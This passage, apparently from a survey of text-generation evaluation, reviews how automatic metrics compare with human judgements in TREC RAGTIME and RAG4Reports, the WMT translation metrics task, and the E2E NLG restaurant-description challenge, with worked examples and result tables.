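A sister track, RAGTIME, tested how well a program reproduces the assessors' scores. Systems wrote reports from news in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. In the 2025 round, described in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026), assessors wrote the nuggets as questions with answers, about 16 per request, and checked the short reports sentence by sentence. A nugget counted as covered only if the cited documents supported the sentence that contained it. The final score, F1,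 was the harmonic mean of nugget coverage and sentence support, the share of sentences that their citations supported.

The program, Auto-ARGUE, did the same checks with the language model Llama 3 70B:

| Score | Agreement on whole systems (Kendall's τ) | Agreement on single requests (Pearson's *r*) |
|---|---|---|
| Nugget coverage | 0.549 | 0.604 |
| Sentence support | 0.663 | 0.440 |
| F1 | 0.622 | 0.607 |

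On nugget coverage, Auto-ARGUE ranked about 77% of system pairs in the same order as the assessors did, ignoring ties. It was also far more lenient than the assessors. The organisers' own system covered 50% of the nuggets according to Auto-ARGUE and 23% according to the assessors.

These figures don't test the whole automatic procedure, because Auto-ARGUE used the assessors' nuggets. The human scores also include judgments by GPT-5 Mini, which did 7,961 of the 25,032 citation checks after an error in distributing the work left them undone. On a sample that people had also judged, its precision and recall were about 0.81.

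### RAG4Reports

The organisers of RAGTIME then used its results for a shared task for evaluators, held with a workshop at ACL 2026. According to the RAG4Reports task description, teams received the 2025 reports and ranked the systems, both for each request and overall. The organisers compared these rankings with the human one. Evaluators could be fully automatic or use the assessors' list of essential facts.

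Tran, McCarthy and colleagues (2026) reproduce the results in *UNH @ Rag4Reports*. They are students and their teacher at the University of New Hampshire, and they submitted evaluators from a course.

| Evaluator | Whole systems (Kendall's τ) | Single requests |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-ARGUE with the assessors' facts (organisers) | 0.636 | 0.607 |
| Citation accuracy (New Hampshire) | 0.559 | 0.168 |
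| Retrieval quality (New Hampshire) | 0.469 | 0.415 |
| Best grade on any generated question (Crucible) | 0.390 | 0.356 |
| Nugget coverage (team "tiet") | 0.289 | 0.599 |
| Number of characters in the report | 0.222 | 0.229 |

The best submission, citation accuracy, uses a small language model to check whether the first document cited for a sentence supports it. The score is the share of cited sentences that pass. This doesn't measure informativeness, and because the model isn't given the request, a well-cited report on the wrong subject would score highly. The metric still ranked the systems well because bad citations lower both parts of the human F1. On individual requests, it was among the weakest evaluators, while tiet's nugget coverage was nearly as good as Auto-ARGUE.

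Tran and colleagues found the same split in tests on development data. Their checklist of five points that a report should contain had a τ of 0.669 with nugget coverage and −0.048 with citation support. Citation accuracy had a τ of 0.245 with nugget coverage and 0.527 with citation support. Combining the two scores into F1 hides this difference, so a team that wants to measure content has to look at nugget coverage on its own.

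A second task asked for new reports, which Auto-ARGUE scored. The winner was Crucible, which Dietz and Yang describe in *Crucible @ Rag4Reports*. Yang was also one of the organisers. Their program generates 20 questions that a report should answer, finds a passage for each and joins the passages together. The winning version copied the passages verbatim and scored 0.965 for sentence support and 0.470 for nugget coverage. Dietz and Yang argue that the order doesn't affect readability because each sentence makes sense by itself. Readers may disagree, and nugget scores can't be used to test the claim because they ignore order. The Pyramid method also ignores order, and Nenkova and colleagues assumed that a separate evaluation would cover the writing.

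Dietz and Yang also warn of circularity. If a generator builds its report around generated nuggets and a similar model generates the evaluation nuggets, the score may rise without benefiting readers. They write that reliable evaluation must involve human assessors, although their own evaluator uses none.

### Who chooses the facts

All these methods make informativeness countable once there is a list of facts. The Pyramid method derives the list from what several writers' summaries have in common, which works if the writers have the same reader in mind. Clearer instructions probably help. In 2010 TAC gave its writers a list of aspects to cover, and the average Pyramid score of the human initial summaries rose to 0.78 from 0.68 the year before, though the topics had also changed.

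Each RAGTIME request includes a background describing the requester, such as an archaeologist who is leading an expedition and wants a report on the architecture of Machu Picchu. Assessors choose the nuggets to suit that person. Eleven of the 50 problem statements came with two different backgrounds, so the same report could be informative for one requester and inadequate for the other, a difference that a majority vote among writers would obscure.

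Language models can produce lists much faster than people can, but the lists may differ. In RAGTIME's dry run, models turned the passages that assessors had highlighted into 146 questions per request, about nine times as many as the assessors wrote for the main task. The 2026 round adds a task on generating such questions, and *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) is a system that generates them.

The newest results, from the TREC 2026 RAG track, suggest how much the choice of list matters. Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, report strict vital recall for their own systems and for the track as a whole. GPT-6.1 Sol did the matching throughout, and only the source of the list changed between the last two columns:

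| | 17 requests, human criteria | 25 requests, human nuggets | Same 25, generated nuggets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best in the track | 0.892 | 0.729 | 0.666 |
| Median of the track | 0.716 | 0.488 | 0.155 |
| sol-research-first (uses GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.892 | 0.684 | 0.649 |
| owa-glm5 (uses the open-weight model GLM-5) | 0.853 | 0.550 | 0.288 |

With generated nuggets, the median fell by two thirds, and the gap between Zendel and colleagues' two systems grew from 0.13 to 0.36. Longer answers also had a bigger advantage. Within a request, the average correlation between length and coverage (of all nuggets, vital or not) was 0.72 for the generated nuggets and 0.42 for the human criteria on the other 17 requests. Long lists of minor facts would have this effect, though length also varies with system design.

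Even a list written by people may leave out what readers value. On the first 17 requests, assessors compared reports side by side and preferred owa-glm5 to sol-research-first on 13, although owa-glm5 covered fewer of the required points. Its reports were shorter and easier to read, but the preference was not strongest on the requests where readability differed most, so the reason remains unclear. On the other 25 requests, the assessors wrote their own nuggets before comparing the reports, and they preferred sol-research-first more often. That difference was not significant and the requests were different, so the results don't establish that listing the facts first changed the assessors' preferences.

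## Machine translation: the WMT metrics task

A translation should convey everything that the source text conveys, so nobody has to choose which facts to include. Raters may disagree about whether a translation does this, but they check the same thing every year and in every language. This helps explain why machine translation has the longest-running competition between metrics. WMT has held its metrics task since 2008, according to *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024), the report on the 2024 round.

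### How a round works

The call for the 2021 round, WMT's *Shared Task* (2021), describes the procedure. In late July the organisers released source texts, human reference translations and the outputs of that year's news translation systems. Teams had two weeks to return scores for whole systems, single segments or both. Reference-free metrics also scored the human translations as if they were system outputs. The official comparison with human ratings used Pearson's *r* for systems and Kendall's τ for segments. Von Däniken and colleagues, who later reused the data, count 15 metrics in that round.

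Teams have little chance to tune a metric to the human ratings. In 2026, WMT did not expect these ratings to be complete until around September, weeks after entries had closed. Until then, the submission site showed only correlations with simple automatic scores, which were enough for a team to notice a faulty file.

### From rankings to marked errors

WMT has several times changed the human judgements it tests metrics against. Until 2015 raters ranked translations of the same sentence against each other, and from 2016 they rated each one directly. The best systems eventually became too good for this method. The 2021 call cites a study in which professional translators re-evaluated outputs from 2020. WMT's ratings correlated poorly with the professionals' judgements for English–German and Chinese–English. Metrics based on pre-trained networks agreed with the professionals better than WMT's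 raters did, so some metrics that seemed wrong in 2020 may have been right.

From 2021 the official results used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which experts mark every error and give it a category and a severity. In the weighting that Freitag and colleagues describe, a major error adds 5 points to a segment's score, a minor one 1 point and a minor punctuation error 0.1. A segment too garbled to annotate gets 25. If a system translates "Le musée a rouvert lundi après deux ans de travaux" as "The museum reopened on Tuesday, after two years of repairs", the wrong day is a major error and the comma a minor punctuation error, so the segment gets 5.1 points. A system's score is its average over all segments. In 2024 GPT-4's translations from English into Spanish averaged 0.12, equivalent to about one minor error in every eight segments.

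Such ratings are expensive. In 2024 Google and the translation company Unbabel paid for them, using 18 professional translators for two language pairs and four trained annotators for a third. Even so, the ratings covered only part of the test set and only the systems that scored best on automatic metrics.

Experts can also be given a faulty source text. In 2024, they checked translations of speech into German and Spanish against automatic transcripts that contained mistakes, whereas the human translators had worked from a correct version. One human translation into German got 4.96 error points on speech and 1.84 on news. Speech was harder for nearly all systems, but part of the difference arose because experts penalised correct translations that didn't match the mistakes in the transcript.

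In 2025 WMT used a cheaper method, error span annotation (ESA), for most languages. Raters mark errors as major or minor without categorising them, then give the whole segment a score from 0 to 100. In the 2026 version, which is contrastive, raters see three systems' translations on the screen at once. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) report that they took part without any ratings of the new kind to develop their evaluator on, and could not know how these would differ from the old ones. They therefore preferred a prompt whose results changed little when they moved the cut-off between good and bad translations, even if another prompt did better at its best cut-off on the 2025 data.

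### Pairwise accuracy and ties

The way of comparing metrics with raters changed too. From 2021 to 2023 WMT used pairwise accuracy at system level, which is the share of system pairs for which the metric and the raters agree on the better system. It treats all disagreements alike, even if the raters could hardly separate the two systems. In 2024 WMT replaced it with soft pairwise accuracy (SPA):

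$$\mathrm{SPA} = \text{average over all pairs of}\ \big(1 - |p_{\text{human}} - p_{\text{metric}}|\big)$$

Each *p* comes from a significance test of whether the first system is better than the second. It is near 0 if the first is clearly better, near 1 if it is clearly worse and about 0.5 if there is little evidence either way. If *p* is 0.45 for the raters and 0.55 for the metric, plain accuracy counts the pair as an error, but SPA gives the metric 0.9 for it.

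Single segments raise the problem of ties. Two translations without errors have the same MQM score, but a metric that calculates to several decimals will almost never score them exactly alike. Deutsch and colleagues proposed a solution in 2023. A tie counts as correct if the raters have it too, and the metric may treat differences below some threshold as ties. The organisers set the threshold at whatever value gives that metric its best accuracy, a step known as tie calibration. Take four translations of one sentence:

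| Translation | Raters (MQM, as a negative score) | Metric | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.92 | 90 |
| B | 0 | 0.90 | 90 |
| C | −1 | 0.60 | 90 |
| D | −5 | 0.70 | 70 |

There are six pairs. The metric separates A and B, which the raters tied, and it reverses C and D, so its accuracy is 4/6. A threshold of 0.05 ties A and B, which raises the accuracy to 5/6. The judge also starts at 4/6, because it fails to separate C from A and from B. Calibration can't help it, since a threshold can only create ties. An evaluator that gives mostly round numbers is therefore at a disadvantage if the raters use a fine scale.

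### How trained metrics overtook BLEU

COMET, the best-known trained metric, uses a pre-trained multilingual network to turn the source, the translation and the reference into one vector each, *s*, *h* and *r*. It joins these into a longer vector:

$$x = [\,h;\ r;\ h \odot s;\ h \odot r;\ |h-s|;\ |h-r|\,]$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors number by number. The products and differences indicate where the translation's vector differs from those of the source and the reference. A small network converts *x* into a score. The 2022 version, COMET-22, was trained mainly on WMT's direct ratings from 2017 to 2019. CometKiwi, a related metric, uses no reference and processes the source and the translation together. Google's MetricX trains first on direct ratings and then on a mixture of direct and MQM ratings, with synthetic examples added in both stages (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues,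 2024, *MetricX-24*).

The 2022 round tested metrics on news, social media, online shopping and chat. In *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022) concluded that researchers should stop using BLEU because neural metrics are "better and more robust". The 2023 and 2024 rounds again favoured trained metrics. In the 2024 ranking, which averages accuracy over three language pairs at both the system and segment levels, BLEU scored 0.589, COMET-22 0.688 and the winner, MetaMetrics-MT, 0.725.

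The organisers included "sentinel" metrics, which lack essential information, as reference points. One that uses only the source, and so can't distinguish between translations of it, scored 0.513. COMET-22's margin over that score was more than twice BLEU's. But another sentinel, which uses only the translation, with no source or reference to compare it with, scored 0.650, higher than BLEU and BERTScore. Some of the trained metrics' lead in 2024 may therefore have come from recognising the kind of text that good systems produce, rather than from checking its meaning.

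### The 2025 round

In 2025 WMT merged the metrics task with its task on quality estimation, the evaluation of translations without a reference. The merged task had three subtasks: predicting the raters' score for a translation, marking the wrong words, and correcting them. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task*, by Lavie and colleagues, gives the example of a system that translates "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") as "I don't speak Spanish!", which raters scored 25 out of 100.

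The organisers made the test harder than before by using long passages, choosing sources for their difficulty and covering 16 language pairs, including English into Bhojpuri and Maasai. They also had twelve general language models score translations using a simple prompt and no reference. The table shows results for the 14 language pairs with references. YiSi-1 resembles BERTScore but gives rare words more weight, chrF counts shared runs of characters, and GEMBA is a prompted language model. The versions of GEMBA and MetricX differ between the two years.

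| Evaluator | 2024, both levels | 2025, systems | 2025, without tuned systems | 2025, segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | – | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.489 |
| GEMBA | 0.711 | 0.811 | 0.819 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.630 | 0.791 | 0.789 | 0.558 |
| chrF | 0.608 | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | 0.589 | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.543 |
| MetricX | 0.721 | 0.711 | 0.756 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | 0.688 | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.539 |

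BLEU beat COMET-22 at both levels, three years after the organisers had told everyone to stop using BLEU. Lavie and colleagues call the strength of the older metrics surprising. Their additional analyses explain part of it, but they don't claim to have explained it fully.

Training a translation system on a metric, like re-ranking its outputs with one, inflates the system's score on that metric. Lavie and colleagues repeated the comparison using only systems unlikely to have done either, mostly general language models and public translation services. COMET-22 rose to 0.770, level with BLEU. Optimising systems for the metric therefore explains why COMET-22 fell behind at system level, but not why it lost the lead it had in 2024.

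Unfamiliar languages and unusual mistakes probably matter as well. Some systems wrote Serbian in Latin script when the task required Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well evaluators could identify catastrophic translations, defined as those that the raters scored below 10 out of 100. For Serbian, a second human rater reached an F1 of 86%, GPT-4.1 74%, COMET-22 42% and BLEU 18%. BLEU's good overall result is therefore not explained by an ability to detect catastrophic translations.

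The language models' weakness on single segments has at least two possible causes. The first is the missing reference. TASER, a prompted version of OpenAI's o3, scored 0.499 on segments without the reference and 0.549 with it, close to YiSi-1's score. The second is that the models may tie too many pairs by giving many translations the same round score. The source-only sentinel, which ties every pair, scored 0.193 on segments, so the raters tied only about a fifth of the pairs. A judge gets no credit for tying any of the others. Lavie and colleagues did not test this second explanation.

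References help only if they are good. The system-level scores of BLEU, chrF and YiSi-1 were about 0.15 lower on the language pairs with the worst human references than on those with the best. Many language-model judges that used no reference did better on the pairs with poor references.

Marking the errors was much harder than scoring. The best submission averaged 13% on character-level F1, which gave half credit for the wrong severity. The paper gives 47% for a second human rater, a figure that *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) repeats, but the values for the 14 language pairs average 40%. The value was 93% for Maasai, because whole segments were often wrong and both raters marked everything, but 12% for Japanese and Chinese, where the raters hardly agreed on where the errors were. Programs have since improved. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) presents ORBIT,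 a language-model evaluator that marks errors at expert level for about a twentieth of the cost, in tests centred on English–Russian.

The correction subtask attracted six entries, four of which made the translations worse on average according to CometKiwi, which served as the judge. In the scoring subtask of the same round, CometKiwi reached only 0.526 at system level, hardly more than the 0.509 of the sentinel metric, which is not given the translations. So the corrections may have been better or worse than these results suggest.

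### Challenge sets

Average scores can hide a weakness that affects few sentences, so WMT also collects challenge sets. In 2021 these paired good translations with deliberately corrupted ones, and a metric had to score the good one higher. Since then, other researchers, called "Breakers", have written and submitted examples that they expect metrics to score wrongly. The teams in the other subtasks score these examples along with the normal test data, and the Breakers analyse the scores. The results don't count towards the official ranking.

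The 2024 sets covered African languages, biomedical texts, more than a hundred linguistic phenomena and odd outputs such as empty strings. In 2025 the Breakers found that evaluators could still give high scores to fluent text unrelated to the source. They also found systematic gender bias, erratic scores for very poor translations and weak agreement with raters on languages with little training data.

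### The 2026 round

For 2026, WMT replaced the correction subtask with one in which programs judge whether a segment is free of errors and can be released without a human check. WMT scores them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which gives no credit for labelling every segment the same way. Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, also announced that human raters would now evaluate all translation systems, instead of only those selected using metrics. Reference translations, previously written from scratch, now came from people editing machine output or from automatic generation and selection.

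Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, reproduces some of the official results for the scoring subtask, averaged over eight language pairs:

| Evaluator | Uses a reference | Segments | Systems (SPA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| BERTScore | Yes | 0.496 | 0.858 |
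| CometKiwi | No | 0.426 | 0.724 |

Language models now led at both levels, by a wide margin on single segments. Better models are one likely reason, but the measure also changed. The segment column now gives the Pearson correlation between the raters' and the evaluator's score differences for pairs of translations, instead of accuracy with ties. This measure penalises ties less, which favours language models that tend to give round scores. The change in references may also have hurt the metrics that depend on them. At system level, the models' lead over chrF was only about 0.03.

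Elaborate prompting added little. The Hunyuan team built TransRubric, which prompts a language model to check a translation against a list of error types before scoring it. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, it averaged 0.832 over the two levels, against 0.830 for the plain Gemini entry. Evaluators that use less compute may be good enough for many purposes. Garland and Berger's system prompts GPT-5.4 for a score without reasoning or a list of errors. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues report in *CompactQE* that open models with under 30 billion parameters beat traditional neural metrics at ranking systems.

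The Hunyuan team also measured how noisy human scores are for single segments. Ten professional annotators scored the same 651 translations between Chinese and English. Their scores for a typical translation had a standard deviation of 15.6 points out of 100. On average, they agreed with the experts' final judgement on 54.7% of pairs, even though that judgement was built from their own scores. TransRubric agreed with the final judgement on 59.9%.

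### Why translation got furthest, and what still fails

Every translation metric can take the same input (the source, the translation and perhaps a reference) and measure the same thing, so one program can run on all 21 language pairs of the 2026 task. The ratings from each round also become training data for the next. MetricX-25, for instance, was trained on nine years of them. WMT's organisers publish the scores and ratings with a common program for the calculations, which avoids many of the discrepancies Post found with BLEU. Companies with translation products have had a reason to pay for expert raters.

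The criteria for a good translation are becoming less uniform, however. WMT's 2026 instructions specify the formality and style expected of translations in each domain, and evaluators may take these into account. A translation can now keep the whole meaning of its source and still be wrong for its purpose, as a summary or a reply can.

Long texts are another difficulty, because many metrics were trained on single sentences. One 2025 entry, SEGALE, splits a passage into sentences, aligns them with the source and penalises any that are missing or added before averaging the scores. It was meant to improve on the reference-free version of MetricX-25 for long texts, but it scored 0.654 at system level, below MetricX-25's 0.681.

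Once a metric becomes standard, developers also start optimising for it, and Lavie and colleagues warn them not to evaluate a system with a metric that played any part in its training. The Hunyuan team developed TransRubric to measure progress and guide the development of its translation models, then used it as the main measure when announcing them. The team also reported GEMBA scores produced by a different language model. On those scores, its largest model still ranked first among models that answer without extended reasoning, but by a smaller margin.

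Yang and colleagues' counts show that BLEU is still widely used, and its 2025 result may encourage people to keep using it. But small gains in BLEU still mean little. Lavie and colleagues calculated that a difference of 0.87 BLEU points between two systems has an 80% chance of being statistically significant. The difference has to be 3.0 points for an 80% chance that human raters also find a significant difference in the same direction.

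## The E2E NLG Challenge: describing restaurants from data

Informativeness ought to be easy to measure for programs that describe database records, because the record fixes what the text should convey. A group at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh ran the E2E NLG Challenge in 2017 and 2018, giving teams restaurant records to describe. "E2E" stands for end-to-end, meaning that a program learns to write directly from pairs of records and texts, without anyone marking which words express which fact.

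### Fifty thousand descriptions

Each input gives values for up to eight attributes: name, type of venue, food, price range, customer rating, area, a nearby place, and whether the venue suits families. Crowd workers wrote 51,426 descriptions of 6,039 inputs, for about two cents each. For a fifth of the data, they saw icons on a map instead of words, because a pilot study had found that people who work from pictures borrow less of the input's wording.

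One input in the pilot was a cheap, family-friendly Japanese restaurant called Loch Fyne. A worker who saw the input as text wrote "Loch Fyne is a family friendly restaurant serving cheap Japanese food". A worker who saw it as a picture began with "Serving low cost Japanese style cuisine, Loch Fyne caters for everyone" and added "including families with small children". The descriptions have 11 and 16 words and share only four, including the two in the name. If the first were the only reference, standard BLEU would score the second as zero.

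Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2017), in *The E2E Dataset*, checked 50 of the descriptions and found that 22% omitted something and 18% added something. The paper says workers could skip a value they considered unimportant, but the organisers' later reports say workers had to express everything, though nobody penalised them for omissions. Every omission is an error under the later account, but under the first, workers decided what belonged in *N*, the facts that the reader needs, and programs had to learn to make the same choice.

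### Five metrics and two human ratings

The organisers released the test inputs two weeks before the deadline of 31 October 2017 but withheld the reference texts. *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2018) reports 62 systems from 17 institutions, about a third of them from industry. The teams chose 20 of these systems as their main entries, and the organisers added their own baseline, TGen. Most entries were neural networks that write one word at a time. Five used hand-built rules or templates (sentences with gaps for the values).

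A published script calculated five word-overlap metrics, so every team could score its texts the same way. BLEU, the related NIST and ROUGE-L were already common. METEOR matches single words, including synonyms and other forms of the same word. CIDEr, originally a metric for image captions, gives more weight to n-grams that are rare in the data.

For the human evaluation, crowd workers saw five systems' texts for the same input and scored each on an open-ended scale. To judge quality, they also saw the input and considered grammar, fluency, adequacy "and other important factors". To judge naturalness, they saw only the texts and decided whether a native speaker could have produced them. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2019) explains that workers were not asked about informativeness because even the crowd-written texts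 did not always express every attribute.

Each set of five texts yields ten comparisons between pairs of systems. An algorithm called TrueSkill uses these to update its estimate of each system's strength, making larger changes when a result is surprising. The organisers ran it 200 times on random samples and recorded the range of ranks each system occupied in at least 95% of the runs. They put systems with overlapping ranges in one cluster and treated them as tied. Both criteria produced five clusters.

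### Where the rankings disagreed

| System | Method | Rank on the five metrics | Quality rank | Naturalness rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGen | Neural, with a check on content | 1 | 4 (tied) | 6 |
| Slug | Neural, with a check on content | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| DANGNT | Rules | 11 | 4 (tied) | 7 |
| TUDA | Hand-written templates | 14 | 2 | 8 |
| FORGe3 | Templates taken from the data | 18 | 16 | 21 |
| Sheff2 | Neural, no check on content | 19 | 21 | 1 |
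| FORGe1 | Grammar rules | 21 | 12 | 18 |

The ranks run from 1 to 21 and don't take the clusters into account. TUDA, for example, ranks second for quality but is in a cluster of 13 systems. Even so, some differences are too large to be noise. Raters found Sheff2's texts the most natural when they couldn't see the input, but put them in the bottom cluster for quality when they could. TUDA was near the top for quality but in the lower half on the metrics, where it came first on METEOR and sixteenth on BLEU. Templates did not guarantee quality, as the two systems that extracted theirs from the crowd workers' texts came fifteenth and sixteenth.

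Across all 21 systems, the average of the five metrics has a Spearman correlation of 0.48 with both quality and naturalness (calculated from the published results). The two human rankings correlate with each other at only 0.18, so no metric could have predicted both well. Sheff2 and another neural system, Chen, strongly affect these figures. Both produced texts of about 17 words, while the references average 24, and short texts score badly on overlap. Without these two systems, the metrics' correlation rises to 0.82 for naturalness and falls to 0.35 for quality, so for most systems the metrics measured something close to naturalness.

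Dušek and colleagues also correlated metrics with ratings of single texts, separately for each system. The 210 correlations range from −0.13 to 0.19. Nineteen are significant, and chance alone would produce about ten. Dušek and colleagues attribute the conflicting rankings to these weak correlations, but this can't be the whole explanation, because metrics and ratings can agree when averaged over many texts even if they hardly agree on single texts.

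Omitted content was the most common error. The better neural systems generated several candidate texts and preferred those that covered the input. None of the systems in the bottom two quality clusters did this, and most of them also wrote the shortest texts. Rule-based and template-based systems tended to write longer texts.

No system matched the variety of the human texts. A sample of one random human text per input contained 542 different words, excluding restaurant names, while TUDA used 57. Adapt, a neural system designed for variety, used 455, but it came seventeenth for quality and nineteenth for naturalness. Overlap metrics also penalise variety. Dušek and colleagues concluded that developers who want varied texts need an especially strict check on content.

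### Metrics find bad texts more easily than good ones

The organisers had reason to expect problems with the metrics. In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017) had tested 21 of them on 2,460 texts generated by three systems from three older datasets about restaurants and hotels. The metrics included BLEU and similar measures, as well as measures of grammar and readability, such as sentence length, that need no reference text. Three crowd workers scored each text from 1 to 6. For informativeness, they judged whether it gave "all the useful information" from the input.

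For each kind of metric, the table shows the strongest correlation in each of the six combinations of system and dataset, given as a range. The correlations are absolute values of Spearman's ρ for single texts.

| Criterion | Best word-based metric | Best grammar or readability measure |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 0.09–0.30 | 0.09–0.33 |
| Naturalness | 0.10–0.20 | 0.17–0.28 |
| Quality | 0.09–0.18 | 0.11–0.31 |

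Even these figures overstate how well any single metric performs, because the best metric differs from cell to cell. Random numbers reached a correlation of 0.09. The highest correlation with informativeness, 0.33, came from the number of words per sentence. Noisy ratings explain only part of why the correlations are low. The raters' agreement was 0.45. If that is the reliability of one rater, the combined ratings of three have a reliability of about 0.71, and a perfect metric could still reach a correlation of about 0.84 with them.

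Novikova and colleagues were more optimistic about using metrics to compare whole systems. On each of the three datasets, the system with more word overlap was also the one that raters found more informative. But each dataset had only two systems, so random guessing would pick the right one on all three datasets one time in eight.

They then divided the texts by informativeness rating. Word-based metrics correlated with the ratings at 0.3 to 0.5 among texts rated 1 or 2, but at 0.2 at most among the others. Their examples suggest why. One output only repeated "i but", which matches no reference, whereas a good text may match its reference closely or barely at all. Raters gave "Well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello" a 6, but its overlap scores averaged 1.4 when converted to the same scale, because the reference was "the donatello has internet".

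A low metric score is a reason to read a text, though many low-scoring texts will turn out to be fine. Raters gave low ratings to at most 7% of the outputs and good ratings for informativeness to 79%, so most of the comparisons were between texts that metrics can't distinguish. Ties between good texts make this worse, as they do in translation. When Novikova and colleagues rounded the metric scores to the raters' scale, more of the metrics could predict which restaurant description raters would find more informative.

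### Counting the attributes

Slot error rate (SER) avoids the problem of wording by comparing the text with the input. A slot is an attribute that has a value. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, define it as

$$\mathrm{SER} = \frac{\text{missing} + \text{added} + \text{wrong}}{\text{number of slots in the input}}$$

The challenge's own version also counted repetitions. One test input has four slots, describing a coffee shop called Clowns that is near All Bar One and has a customer rating of 3 out of 5. Sheff2 produced "Clowns is a pub near All Bar One". The type of venue is wrong and the rating is missing, so the SER is 2/4 = 0.5. Another input has three slots, describing a coffee shop called Cotto near The Bakers. TGen expressed all three but added a low price range, so the SER is 1/3. For both texts together, the SER is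 (2 + 1)/(4 + 3) = 0.43.

By the earlier informativeness formula, the first text conveys two of four facts and the second conveys all three. Missing and wrong values reduce informativeness. Added values are also errors but don't reduce it, so a developer should look at the three counts separately.

A program can count errors by searching the text for typical phrases. In the challenge, the share of a system's texts that such a program found free of errors ranged from 5% for Sheff2 to 100% for TUDA. This share has a Spearman correlation of 0.82 with the quality ranking, far above the overlap metrics' 0.48, but its correlation with naturalness is −0.06. Raters who could see the input evidently cared a great deal about content.

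The search works well on generated texts because programs use few phrasings. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser manually checked 400 texts by versions of TGen and found that the search had misjudged two. It made mistakes on 39 of 200 human-written texts. TUDA's perfect score is also partly due to its small set of templates, which the search patterns cover well. Crowd workers found only 74% of TUDA's texts free of errors, though nobody checked their judgments.

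SER measures informativeness well here because the input lists every fact counted in *N* and each attribute has few possible values. Even in this domain, people use wording that the patterns don't cover. One crowd worker described a cheap French restaurant as "providing wine and cheese at a low cost". A search for the word "French" would report a missing value, and it would not count the wine as an addition because the input has no slot for it. A summariser or dialogue system has no list of slots, and anyone writing one would also have to decide whether to weight all its items equally, as SER does.

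Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, removed the need for search patterns. They turn the input into simple sentences. A neural network then tests whether the text implies these sentences, which reveals omissions, and whether the sentences imply the text, which reveals additions. The method can handle new wordings and other kinds of data, but it still needs the input to contain all the facts the text should convey.

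### Cleaning the data

The SER of the crowd workers' texts, measured by the same pattern search, was 17.7% in the training data and 11.5% in the test data. For example, one input placed a coffee shop by the river, but one of its references put it in the city centre, so a metric would have given a system a higher score for repeating the mistake.

Correcting so many texts by hand would have been laborious, so Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser kept the texts and had the program change the inputs to match them. They then trained TGen on both versions:

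| Training data | Test data | BLEU | SER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 66.4 | 4.27% |
| Cleaned | Original | 66.2 | 0.12% |
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 40.7 | 0.87% |

Cleaning the training data removed 97% of the content errors, and BLEU fell slightly. A manual check of 100 texts confirmed the improvement, with missing values down from 22 to none. The cleaned test set has more varied inputs and about half as many references for each, which lowers BLEU by 25 points for the same system (last row), so scores from papers that use different versions of the test set may not be comparable.

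The cleaning was incomplete. Toyama, Sudoh and Nakamura (2022), in *E2E Refined Dataset*, corrected the labels by hand and compared the earlier versions with their own. In the original training data they counted 10,931 omissions, 10,028 additions and 9,290 wrong values. The cleaned version still had 23 omissions, 4,475 additions and 5,795 wrong values. They also corrected more than 3,700 typing errors and removed about 1,500 duplicates. Papers can now refer to several different datasets as "E2E".

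### A benchmark for training methods

Much recent work uses the data to compare more efficient ways of fine-tuning language models, which has little to do with evaluating text. These comparisons use the same five overlap metrics. *VeFA* (2025) trains versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, following the set-up made standard by LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method. *A Riemannian Geometry for Low-rank Adaptation* (2026) also uses GPT-2 and chooses its learning rates on separate validation data.

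Other papers choose their results on the test set, which raises scores by selecting lucky runs. *iMuon* (2026) reports the run with the highest test BLEU and describes this as the E2E reporting protocol, although the original participants never saw the test references. *Towards Efficient Post-Training via Fourier-Driven Adapter Architectures* (2025) likewise reports its best test performance over 30 rounds of training. Its smallest model, GPT-2 Small, reaches a BLEU of 66.5, compared with 65.9 for the TGen baseline in 2017. A gain that small doesn't show whether the descriptions became more accurate, since TGen's BLEU barely changed when nearly all its content errors disappeared.

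## The Accuracy Evaluation Shared Task: errors in basketball reports

In the E2E challenge, teams submitted text generators, and the organisers learned about metrics as a by-product. Translation and summarisation already had tasks in which teams submitted metrics. Under a proposal for data-to-text generation, teams would score each text in a common set and rank the systems. The set would include texts from existing systems, texts by human writers and texts that the organisers had deliberately altered, and teams would find out only later which were which.

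The Accuracy Evaluation Shared Task apparently never ran. In December 2020 the International Natural Language Generation Conference hosted the first workshop on Evaluating NLG Evaluation. The workshop's call for papers (EvalNLGEval, 2020) offered only an "unshared task", in which participants could use the outputs and ratings of three earlier shared tasks, including E2E, for any purpose. The workshop's programme (EvalNLGEval, *1st Workshop on Evaluating NLG Evaluation*, 2020) lists ten contributions but no results from a scoring task.

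At the same conference, Reiter and Thomson (2020) proposed a narrower task in *Shared Task on Evaluating Accuracy*, which did take place. Teams would look for factual errors in generated reports of basketball games, using a metric, human readers or both.

### Marking errors by type

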